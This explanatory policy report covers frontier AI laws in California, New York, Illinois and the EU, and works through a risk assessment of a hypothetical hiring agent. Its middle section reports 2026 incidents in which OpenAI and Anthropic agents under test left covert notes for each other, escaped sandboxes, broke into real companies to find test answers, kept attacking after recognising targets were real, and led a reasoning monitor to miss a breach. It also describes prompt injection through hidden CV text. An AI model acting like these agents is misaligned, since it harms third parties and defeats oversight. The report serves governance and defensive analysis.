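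The audit partly answers the complaint that SB 53 offers no systematic way to check compliance. If a framework promises that outside experts will test every new model for cyberattack abilities, an auditor can ask for the experts' contracts and test results. But the audit covers compliance, not the safety of the model, so an auditor could accurately report that a company had fully followed a weak framework.

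Audits are also limited in what they can prevent because they follow the calendar rather than model releases. A company could deploy a model in February without an auditor reviewing the decision until the following winter. Illinois also sets no deadline for completing the first audit, only for publishing it once the company has it. For any particular model, the audit is mostly a check after the model is deployed, though it might improve how the company assesses the next one.

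California and New York both considered requiring audits. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required them yearly from 2030, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said the delay would give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require audits. New York's RAISE Act required one when the legislature first passed it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), but the amended version does not. Illinois has kept its audit requirement, which starts two years earlier than the one in California's draft, so qualified auditors could be in short supply.

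### No approval before release

None of the four laws lets an authority approve or refuse a model before release. The AI Office receives a report, but the developer does not have to wait for an answer. The Commission can now demand information, obtain access to a model and have it recalled, but it will normally use these powers after the model is released.

New York and Illinois come closest in form to requiring a licence. In both states, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts. Neither law allows the state to reject a statement because the model is dangerous, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. New York's office can write further rules, including new reporting requirements. These could give it more information about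 models but would not clearly let it block one.

The original RAISE Act went further and would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would still have judged the risk first, and a court would have reviewed that judgement later. The Code's rule on acceptable risk works similarly for companies that sign the Code.

Requiring regulators to approve models would raise practical problems. Regulators lack agreed criteria for what is safe enough, and they would need enough experts to review models quickly. The experts who led the drafting of the Code assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and still thought that the Commission's AI safety unit should grow to 100 people. They also warned that hundreds of models might pass the EU's threshold within a few years. An approval office for all of them would either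 be very large or become a bottleneck.

But because these laws don't require approval, they depend on developers to judge their own models when they have most to gain from a favourable answer. Publishing assessments helps if outsiders can spot a poor one, but on release day they have only a summary, and by the time they have studied it the model may be running in thousands of agents.

### Proposals to go further or override the states

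The state laws may not last in their present form. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois passed its law even though the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers. In Congress, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would override state rules, and Democrats plan to require independent testing, but none of these proposals is law.

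The state statutes already allow for a federal law. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law overrides it. All three states also let developers meet at least some of their duties by following a federal standard that the state has accepted as equivalent. In California and New York, this covers incident reporting (a later section gives the deadlines). In Illinois, it can cover the whole law, but only if the federal standard requires an equivalent independent audit. If Congress set a standard that did not require audits and left the state laws in force, developers would still need an auditor for Illinois.

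The Illinois audit examines a company's compliance, so compulsory independent testing would fill a different gap by examining the model itself. It would matter most if the tests had to finish before release and covered the model working as an agent with real tools. Even then, a test would not amount to approval unless the law also specified what happens when a model fails.

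## Assessing risk before testing and internal use

Between January and July 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers while the companies were still testing the agents. These break-ins are evidence against the assumption behind rules that call for an assessment before deployment, which is that a model can do little damage until customers have it.

Testing a model can be riskier than deploying it. To find out how dangerous a model would be if a hacker used it, a company has to switch off the safeguards in the customer version and tell the model to attack something. Little except the isolation of the test environment then protects outsiders. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold when it restored the instructions and connecting software from its commercial products.

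### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for companies and researchers. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which a model tries to find and exploit security flaws. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part with reduced safeguards.

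In May, agents in training discovered that they could leave notes for one another in a service that supplied them with software packages. By 26 May, some were using a flaw in that service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both around that time. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, which on-call staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had crashed the service, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and closed the gaps they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the response did not realise that the agents were communicating or what that meant.

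The agents reached the internet again the next day. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and they found login details that some of its users had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. In an update to its 21 July announcement, OpenAI (2026) adds that the agents had also used exposed login details for four accounts on four other services.

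OpenAI shut down the research model, removed the package service from its research systems, cut back outbound connections and started building a tool to halt tests across the company. It also delayed its most advanced training runs, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which calls the breach a "warning shot". The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour independently.

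OpenAI had signs of trouble in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. A single assessment before training or testing began would have come too early to use any of them.

### Anthropic's breaches

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. The company stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified three breaches by the next day.

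An outside testing firm, Irregular, built exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic, it did have access, so it did not need to escape from anything to get online.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real and carried on.
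- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package in a public library. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Claude used that company's login details to get further into its systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

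Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and published its report on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest of these breaches had happened about three months before, in April. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asks whether anyone saw unexpected network traffic before 23 July and who was responsible for reviewing the logs. The office says Casar had asked the first question before and Anthropic had not answered it.

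In a later assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth breach, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the breaches. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures than to model failures. It now thinks the models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and were willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the target was real, the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Even the research model may have stopped only by luck, since it kept attacking in most reruns. Anthropic still believes that none of the breaches would have happened if the test environments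 had been cut off from the internet as intended.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the changes the company made. It paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also built a monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Tests have since resumed.

Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google disclosed a similar case in September, in which a Gemini model accessed three real companies' systems during a test.

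### What counts as deployment

No customer was using the agents in these cases, so the companies had not deployed them in the ordinary sense. The EU's AI Act uses more specific terms. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it commercially in the EU. It puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for first use, or starts using it itself in the EU, for its intended purpose. A coding agent that a developer's staff in Dublin use every day could be in service even if it has no customers. It is much harder to argue that an agent undergoing a security test is in service.

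California's SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, but excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Under that definition, Anthropic did not deploy Claude when it let Irregular test the model.

### The EU's research exemption

Article 2(6) of the AI Act excludes models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, but it does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. Other EU laws still apply to the excluded work.

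The limit is fairly easy to apply to the hiring agent. The Act does not regulate the test if the provider runs the agent on old CVs in a closed system before launch, but letting it rank this month's applicants at one employer is a real-world test. For that, Article 60 requires the provider to get the national authority's approval of a test plan and the applicants' informed consent, and to have a way to reverse or disregard the agent's decisions. The test can normally last up to six months.

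The breaches don't fit this limit well, because the agents reached real targets by accident. The Act's definition of real-world testing describes a company deliberately trying out a system for its intended purpose.

A lawyer and a European Commission official disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies when an agent escapes during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), quotes Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry, who says the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Scannell thinks it is a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service because the agent escaped. The unnamed official says the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing but can do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares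 such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The Commission told Soares that developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce a model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". If so, a company could breach the Act by failing to consider whether its test environment would contain the model, even if the model never escaped. The Commission also seems to have applied the Act to testing already. Soares reports that, according to the Commission, OpenAI failed to file a required report about an escape in May.

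Scannell's reading follows Article 2(8) closely, because nothing in the provision ends the exclusion when a test goes wrong. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research before they reach the market. The virus comparison explains why someone should be responsible for an escape, but it does not make the escape count as a sale.

The broader argument has better support in the text. Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use, and the word "development" would mean little if the Act covered nothing before sale. The argument is strongest for models that became products, such as Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's report describes GPT-5.6 as commercially available, and if it was already on sale in the EU in July, testing it then was not pre-market testing. The Commission's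 case is weakest for OpenAI's research model, which did most of the damage at Hugging Face but was never going to be sold.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The breaches took place before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, so the companies may argue that it cannot fine them for earlier conduct.

Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission had confirmed its first requests for information by early September, without naming the recipients. On 9 October the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, held a special meeting on models escaping control. Five days later Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the breaches. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) adds that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily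 and that the AI Office had found them insufficient. The Commission's questions to developers cover security (including whether models can break out of their environments), outside evaluation, and how companies monitor use.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. People familiar with the matter said the breaches could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which is the broader of the two arguments. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson, who said on the record only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings or found that either company broke the law.

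An investigation could end in a fine. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn or recalled, but that achieves nothing if the company never sold the model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out to Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the model and now uses a different one. He suggests that regulators consider restricting models' internet access until the company has fixed the safety problems.

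The inquiry also began late. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, told The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". A regulator that depends on companies' announcements cannot do much about a test while it is still running.

### Internal use in California and Illinois

SB 53 avoids part of the EU's problem because its duties apply to a company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, whether or not it ever sells the model. Its rule on models that evade oversight during internal use also fits the Hugging Face breach quite well.

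The law does not make clear whether testing counts as internal use, or how extensive it must be to require a review beforehand. OpenAI says only a small number of its staff used the research model, but that is a poor measure of the extent of use because a few researchers can start thousands of agents. The breaches fell far below the law's threshold for catastrophic risk, although a developer should probably consider whether the next breach could reach it.

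Illinois has much the same rules as California, where nobody has a routine right to check that developers follow their own frameworks. From 2028, Illinois's yearly audit could provide that check. If a developer had committed in its framework to stopping any test in which an agent left its sandbox, an auditor could ask to see the alert of 27 June and the advice to carry on.

### What to settle before a test

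Before a new model is tested, assessors can examine what would stop it from escaping, on the assumption that it will try. They cannot yet know how it will behave, because the test is meant to find that out. The practices that Anthropic now asks outside testers to follow cover most of the necessary points, and OpenAI's experience suggests a few more.

| Subject | What to decide before the test | What went wrong in 2026 |
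|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Block it by default, and check the block before every evaluation | Irregular and Anthropic did not realise that access was open |
| Credentials | Keep keys outside the environment, and give each run its own limited login | OpenAI's agents shared one login, which helped them gain administrator control |
| Isolation | Use several independent barriers, and have the model try to break them under supervision | One package service gave OpenAI's agents a place to leave notes and a way onto the internet |
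| Supervision | Monitor actions and network traffic live, and name the person who receives alerts | Anthropic generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards |
| Stop rule | List the events that end a run, and decide who may restart it | OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue after an alarm |

Testers also need to check the tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their notes. An agent with an impossible task and plenty of time has a reason to look elsewhere for the answer. Anthropic therefore asks testers to confirm that each task has a solution. It also wants limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a model told that there is no internet may treat everything it reaches as part of the exercise.

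Someone at either firm could have prevented Anthropic's breaches by quickly checking whether the test machine could open an outside web page. OpenAI's breach would have been harder to prevent because its agents used flaws that nobody knew about, and even a careful assessment in April might have approved the sandbox. The stop rule would have mattered more there. If all similar runs had ended automatically when an agent reached the internet, and stayed off until someone senior understood why, OpenAI would have stopped in late May.

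Supervision has weaknesses too. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 breach because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The company's new live monitors caught such behaviour reliably. A record of network traffic would be a useful second check, since it would show a connection to a real company's server regardless of the model's reasoning.

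The hiring agent's provider needs a much shorter plan. The provider can test the agent with invented applicants and a mailbox that cannot send messages outside the company, so that a mistake doesn't reach a real person.

### The case for leaving research alone

A legal duty to assess risks before testing could delay the tests that reveal a model's dangers. OpenAI said its emergency controls came "at the cost of research velocity", and Anthropic learned less about its unreleased models while its outside cybersecurity tests were on hold. Reviewing every run would be impractical. At ten minutes each, the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search would take about 23,500 hours, or roughly 13 years of one person's work. Each assessment would therefore have to cover a type of test environment and be repeated when the environment or the model changed substantially.

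The burden could also fall on the wrong people, such as universities and small testing firms, which have fewer lawyers than OpenAI. Independent testing would suffer if they stopped testing. Some tests also need internet access to be realistic. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access in one of its tests, and the model took unauthorised actions online. That is a reason to supervise such tests closely, but a ban on internet access would leave testers knowing less about what such a model does when connected.

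Penalties might discourage companies from looking for breaches. Anthropic found its own breaches by searching old transcripts, and it might have searched less thoroughly if each discovery had led to a fine. Legislators could reduce this problem by being more lenient with companies that promptly report breaches than with those that hide them.

Hacking laws and lawsuits already apply when an agent breaks into someone's computer, but they are a weaker argument against new duties than they sound, because a victim has to know about the breach. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July did not know until the company told them, so the probability of a lawsuit, in Shavell's terms, had been close to zero. They had also not agreed to take part in anyone's research, which makes it hard to justify leaving the precautions entirely to the researchers.

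A narrow duty would answer most of these objections. It could apply only when the developer of a frontier model, or a tester working for it, removes the safeguards and gives an agent tasks or tools that could harm outsiders. The company would write a containment plan before the test and keep it on file, but would not need approval to start. It would tell the regulator and the victims if an agent escaped. University research on smaller models would remain exempt. EU legislators would probably have to amend Article 2(8) to make the duty binding. The Commission could act sooner by adding the duty to the Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

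## Carrying out a risk assessment of an agent

A containment plan protects outsiders while a company tests an agent. Before an employer uses the hiring agent, someone also has to work out how it could harm applicants and staff. Singapore's government has published a guide to this work, and Article 9 of the EU's AI Act will make much of the work compulsory for high-risk systems. Nannini and colleagues add a sequence of steps for companies under EU law.

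### Singapore's guide and Article 9

According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the country's digital ministry, Singapore's guide was the first comprehensive one in the world for companies that deploy agents. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), dates from May and takes account of comments from more than 60 companies. IMDA, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, wrote it for organisations that build their own agents or buy them. It has four parts:

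- Assess and bound the risks upfront: choose suitable tasks, and limit what the agent can reach while it is still being planned.
- Make humans meaningfully accountable: name the people responsible, and decide which actions need approval.
- Implement technical controls and processes: build in the limits, test the agent, release it gradually and monitor it.
- Enable end-user responsibility: tell users what the agent can do, and train them to supervise it without losing their own skills.

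Most of a risk assessment is about bounding the risk, which means limiting how much harm the agent could do, whatever it decides. For example, an employer may be unable to predict whether an agent will follow malicious instructions in a CV, but it can make sure that the agent has access to little sensitive information.

Article 9 will apply to the hiring agent's provider from December 2027. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must estimate these risks for normal use and foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and repeat the process throughout the system's life, using what it learns after the system is sold.

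The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. If an employer sets a criterion that screens out older applicants, the provider can warn against it but may be unable to prevent it, so the employer needs its own assessment.

Nannini and colleagues start with two steps that are easy to skip. First, the provider works out how many AI systems its product contains, since a part that it also sells separately may need its own assessment. Then it asks the model developer for documentation of the model's limitations. If that documentation has gaps, the provider is still responsible for looking for further risks itself.

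### Listing what the agent can do

The assessor lists the agent's tools, because an agent can only act through them. For each tool, the list shows which system it reaches, whether the agent can change anything there, and whom a mistake would affect. Nannini and colleagues suggest four questions about each tool to find out which other EU laws apply:

- Does it process personal data?
- Does it connect to a product that generates data about its use, such as a smart meter?
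- Does it publish or moderate content on an online platform?
- Does it operate in a regulated sector, such as finance or healthcare?

For the hiring agent, only the first answer is yes. As sold, the agent can

- read all applications from the past year, about 24,000 files;
- read job descriptions and staff records, which are in the same personnel database;
- write scores and rankings to that database;
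- read and change managers' calendars;
- send email to any address.

The people affected include applicants, the referees they name, hiring managers and current staff, who are easy to forget because the product is for recruitment. If the agent passes work to another company's calendar agent, the list should also include anyone the calendar agent affects. Nannini and colleagues note that the international standard on AI impact assessment, ISO/IEC 42005, has no method for following such chains of agents.

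The list may also show that part of the job does not need an agent. IMDA points out that ordinary software that follows fixed steps suits some tasks better. For example, a web page where candidates choose an interview time could replace most of the hiring agent's calendar work.

### Setting the degree of autonomy

The assessor next records which actions the agent takes alone, which need a person's approval and which it can't take at all. One setting for the whole agent would be too crude, because rescheduling an interview and rejecting an applicant have very different consequences.

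IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company, assessed the risks of an agent that handles internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests by itself, including password resets. For another 30%, it proposes a solution that an engineer must approve. Dayos does not let the agent work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

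By the same method, the hiring agent could reschedule interviews on its own and would have no role in job offers. Rejections are harder to classify because they matter a great deal to applicants, can't be fully reversed once the job is filled, and are so numerous that reviewing them would take a recruiter a lot of time. X0PA, a recruitment software company in another of IMDA's examples, keeps human approval for shortlisting and final selection. The hiring agent's employer requires no such approval, so the assessment has to treat every wrong score near the cut-off as a possible wrongful rejection. A later section covers how well human approval works.

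### Finding the possible harms

Some harms come from ordinary errors. The hiring agent misreads CVs laid out in two columns, and an assessor should look for other weak points too. X0PA warns users that agents can misinterpret unusual careers and are less reliable at evaluating candidates with little recorded history. School leavers have hardly any history, and Article 9 requires providers to consider the effect on people under 18.

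The agent's own users can misuse it. The redundancy ranking mentioned earlier is an easily foreseen example, because the agent can already open staff records.

Hostile instructions come from outside, for example in the white text described earlier, which any applicant could add to a CV. IMDA recommends taint tracing, in which the assessor follows untrusted data through the system to see what it could influence. A CV goes to the model, which can search the personnel database and send email, so hidden text might make the agent send the past year's applications to a stranger. This concern is realistic, as Nannini and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents with email access and persistent memory obeyed people who were not their owners.

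Spain's data protection authority offers a quick check called the "rule of 2", which Nannini and colleagues trace to Meta and the programmer Simon Willison. Under this rule, an agent should not do all three of the following without human oversight: process untrusted input, access sensitive data, and take actions that affect people. The hiring agent does all three whenever it rejects someone.

Other agents can cause problems even when each one works as designed. Suppose the employer's budgeting agent closes a vacancy, but the hiring agent never receives the update and keeps inviting candidates. IMDA also warns that agents may share sensitive data with less secure ones, and that an early mistake can grow as later steps build on it. Testing each agent separately might not reveal these failures.

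### Estimating likelihood, severity and reversibility

IMDA treats risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Harm becomes more likely when an agent has more autonomy, a more complex task or more contact with outside data. It becomes more severe when the agent handles sensitive data, can change records or takes actions that are hard to undo. An assessor can use these factors to compare two designs, but they don't give numerical values for likelihood or severity.

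Suppose the hiring agent wrongly rejects 1% of one employer's 2,000 monthly applications. That is 20 people a month, or 240 a year.

A leak of applicants' files would be much rarer. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone tricks the agent into sending out all 24,000 files, the expected loss is also 240 files a year. The wrongful rejections happen every month, though, while the leak would probably not happen for decades and would then affect thousands of people at once. The employer could reconsider a rejected applicant if it found the mistake in time, but it could not recall the leaked files.

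The 1% chance of a leak is also an assumption. At 0.1% the expected loss would be 24 files a year, and at 5% it would be 1,200. An assessor who cannot justify any of these figures can calculate a break-even point instead. If a leaked file is as harmful as a wrongful rejection, the leak is the larger risk once its yearly chance exceeds 1%. If a leaked file is only a tenth as harmful, the break-even point is 10%. People can often agree on whether a risk's probability is above or below the break-even point even if they disagree about the exact figure.

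The provider has to make the same calculation for all 500 of its customers. If each has a 1% chance of a leak in a given year, the provider should expect leaks at five employers a year on average. But because the copies share a model, there might be no leaks for several years and then leaks at hundreds of employers in a single year.

### Cutting permissions

The hiring agent does not need to read 24,000 files to assess one application. The model can score each CV separately, and ordinary code can sort the scores. If the provider limits the agent to the application it is handling and clears its memory afterwards, the agent can no longer access anyone else's application, even if it obeys the hidden text in a malicious CV. The expected loss therefore falls from 240 files a year to none.

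The provider might object that the model ranks people better by comparing them directly. The provider could then limit the agent's access to the files of applicants for one vacancy. With 100 applicants per vacancy, a 1% annual chance of a leak would mean an expected loss of one file a year.

Restricting email would protect less than it appears to. Even if the agent could write only to the address on the application, an attacker could still receive its emails, because they have to apply in order to plant the text.

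Instructing the model never to reveal other people's data would be weaker still. Nannini and colleagues argue that an instruction like this is not a security control, because the model might not follow it. They want the software around the model to make the forbidden action impossible. IMDA likewise prefers fixed technical limits to instructions, especially for riskier actions.

Limiting what the agent can read does not prevent wrongful rejections, because the agent makes those using data it needs. Removing its permission to reject people would help, but recruiters would then have to check every applicant it now rejects. If there are 1,500 of these a month and each check takes five minutes, the checks take 125 hours a month.

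Having a recruiter review only the rejections most likely to be wrong would take much less work. Suppose 150 of the 1,500 rejections involve two-column CVs, and these include 12 of the 20 wrongful ones. The agent is then wrong in 8% of its rejections of two-column CVs and in about 0.6% of the others, a difference that can't be seen in the overall error rate. Code could detect the layout and send those 150 to a recruiter. If the recruiter corrected every mistake, eight wrongful rejections a month would remain.

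The table shows the main risks at one employer under these assumptions.

| Harm | Before any change | Can anyone undo it? | Change | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejection | 240 people a year | Partly, until the job is filled | A recruiter checks rejections of two-column CVs | 96 people a year |
| Applicants' files sent to an outsider | 1% yearly chance of losing 24,000 files | No | The agent can open only the current application | No other applicant's file is exposed |
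| Manager has staff ranked for redundancy | Unknown, but easy to foresee | Partly, if found before dismissals | The agent can't open staff records | A manager could paste the records in |
| Hidden text raises an applicant's score | Unknown | Yes, until someone is hired | Code removes text that a person could not see | Instructions in visible text |
| Lower scores for one sex or ethnic group | Unknown until tested | Rarely | The provider compares selection rates before sale | Depends on the results |
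| Invitations to interviews for closed vacancies | Unknown | Yes, apart from wasted journeys | Code checks the vacancy before each invitation | Vacancies that close after the invitation |

Limiting the database to the current application and its job description deals with the leak and most of the redundancy problem. It also costs little, so the provider should do it even if nobody can agree on the probabilities. Being able to act without that agreement is the main advantage of bounding risk upfront. But tighter limits can make an agent less useful, and they can't prevent harm through actions it needs to perform. The provider still has to measure failure rates, which the next section covers.

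### Judging and accepting what remains

Article 9 sets an order for dealing with risks. The provider first removes or reduces them through design as far as is technically feasible. It then controls the risks it can't eliminate, and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. For example, a provider should limit the agent's access to the database rather than leave all of it open and warn employers in the manual.

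The provider must then judge that each remaining risk is acceptable, and that the overall remaining risk is too. The Act gives no formula for deciding what is acceptable. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, an article about an earlier draft, called the Commission's approach unworkable and recommended considering reasonableness, costs and benefits. Teichmann interprets the final Act partly through the safety-law principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that a company keeps adding safeguards until the next one would cost far more than it is worth.

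For the hiring agent, checking the 150 rejections of two-column CVs takes 12.5 hours a month and prevents 12 wrongful rejections, or about one hour for each one prevented. Checking the other 1,350 rejections would take 112.5 hours and prevent at most eight, or about 14 hours for each. At €30 an hour, that is roughly €420 per person wrongly rejected. That is not obviously too much to pay for a fair chance at a job, and an employer that decides against the extra checks should write down why.

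Whoever accepts the remaining risk needs the authority to stop the project. At PwC Singapore, another of IMDA's examples, a "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use of a report-writing agent, while risk specialists advise on controls. For the hiring agent, a senior manager at the provider would accept the risks of the product, and the employer's head of recruitment would accept the risks of using it.

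The record should give their names, the date, the model version and the full list of permissions. It should also show where each estimate came from and which changes would require a new assessment. Without these details, nobody can later tell whether the agent still poses the same risk that the manager accepted.

### Data protection and fundamental rights assessments

EU law also requires two impact assessments that cover some of the same issues. The GDPR's data protection impact assessment examines the risks to people from the use of their personal data. The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act examines how a particular deployer's use of a high-risk system could affect people's rights.

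| | Article 9 risk management | Data protection impact assessment | Fundamental rights impact assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Provider of a high-risk system | Organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data | Public bodies, private companies providing public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance |
| When | Throughout the system's life, with testing before sale | Before a use of data that is likely to pose a high risk | Before first use, with updates when something changes |
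| Hiring agent at a private company | Provider | Employer | Normally not required |
| Hiring agent at a city council | Provider | Council | Council |

Employers cannot leave the data protection assessment to an agent just because it acts by itself. Nannini and colleagues report that the Spanish authority holds the organisation responsible for what an agent does with personal data if it deploys the agent and determines the agent's purposes. The provider may also have duties if it processes applicants' data for the employer, so the two companies should settle their legal roles in writing.

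The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists six things that a rights assessment must cover: how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often, whom it may affect, what harm it could do them, how people will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including providing a way to complain. The deployer must also send the results to the national authority.

A council using the hiring agent could take much of this from its data protection assessment, which already describes the processing, the applicants and the risk of a leak. But the law firm activeMind.legal explained before the 2026 amendment that such an assessment would not be enough by itself. The council might still have to consider whether people with unusual careers lose access to public jobs, and how a rejected applicant can complain.

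The amendment by the European Parliament and Council lets deployers refer to relevant parts of the data protection assessment or copy them into the rights assessment. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns in *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that this could narrow rights assessments to data protection risks. The wording offers some protection, because a deployer may reuse material only where it already meets one of the obligations in Article 27. A council that refers only to its security measures has not addressed harm to applicants, but authorities may miss the gap if they don't read its assessment carefully.

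Some countries may expect more than Article 27 requires. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that the article is a minimum, so national authorities can examine public bodies' systems more rigorously before deployment, but the provider's duties are the same across the EU. A council can rely on an earlier assessment by the provider or another deployer in a similar case, but it should check that the other organisation gave the agent the same permissions.

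### How a reviewer can spot a bad assessment

An assessment can leave out the worst risks by describing the agent's purpose too narrowly. If the hiring agent's purpose is recorded only as "schedules interviews", the assessment will not cover its rejections of applicants. A reviewer can compare the stated purpose with the sales material, the list of permissions and a sample of the agent's actual activity. For example, an agent that only schedules interviews does not need permission to change applicants' scores.

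Tools added later are easier to detect, provided the employer keeps good records. Suppose someone connects the hiring agent to the payroll six months after approval so that it can include salaries in its letters. The login system would show payroll access that the assessment doesn't list. IMDA recommends a central register of agents and their permissions, which a reviewer could compare with the assessment in a few minutes. Nannini and colleagues suggest saving regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and rules, which would also show when the change happened. The employer could prevent the problem by issuing new login details only after someone has updated the assessment.

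Invented probabilities often look precise. If the assessment gives a 0.01% yearly chance of a leak, the expected loss is 2.4 files, and the risk seems negligible. A reviewer should ask what test, incident record or comparison produced the figure, then repeat the calculation with a probability a hundred times higher. If the conclusion changes, it depends on a number that nobody can support. The reviewer should also check when thresholds were set. Article 9 requires providers to test against measures and thresholds they have set in advance, so a threshold dated after the test results suggests that someone chose it to fit them.

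Supplier claims are the hardest to check, because the employer often can't see how the agent works. Nannini and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of agent developers in one survey disclosed an outside safety evaluation. An assessment that relies on the supplier will often repeat phrases such as "bias-free" or "enterprise-grade security" without naming a test. The reviewer should ask which version the supplier tested, with which tools and on whose CVs. For example, a test in which the agent could not send email would provide little evidence about leaks.

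IMDA advises organisations to ask suppliers for logs of tool use and for logins with limited permissions. If a supplier cannot provide them, the organisation should consider a different product or give the agent less access. A reviewer can also ask for a demonstration with invented applicants in which the agent tries to open a file that the supplier says it can't reach.

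## Testing an agent before release

A demonstration with invented applicants shows that the hiring agent can complete a task once. The provider also needs to know how often the agent goes wrong, and a regulator needs to know how far to trust the provider's estimate.

To test a chatbot, someone can ask it a question and mark the reply. To test an agent, the tester must supply a task, working tools and a safe place to use them, then mark what the agent did as well as what it wrote. The hiring agent's provider could build a copy of an employer's database with 100 invented applicants and ask the agent to fill five interview slots. Afterwards the tester would check four things:

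- the whole task: do five suitable applicants have interviews at times when the manager is free?
- side effects: did anything else change, such as another applicant's score?
- limits: did the agent try to open staff records or write to an outsider, even if the software blocked it?
- consistency: does the agent do equally well when the tester repeats the task ten times?

To answer any of these questions, the tester has to check the database, the mailbox and the log rather than rely on the agent's closing message that it has booked the interviews.

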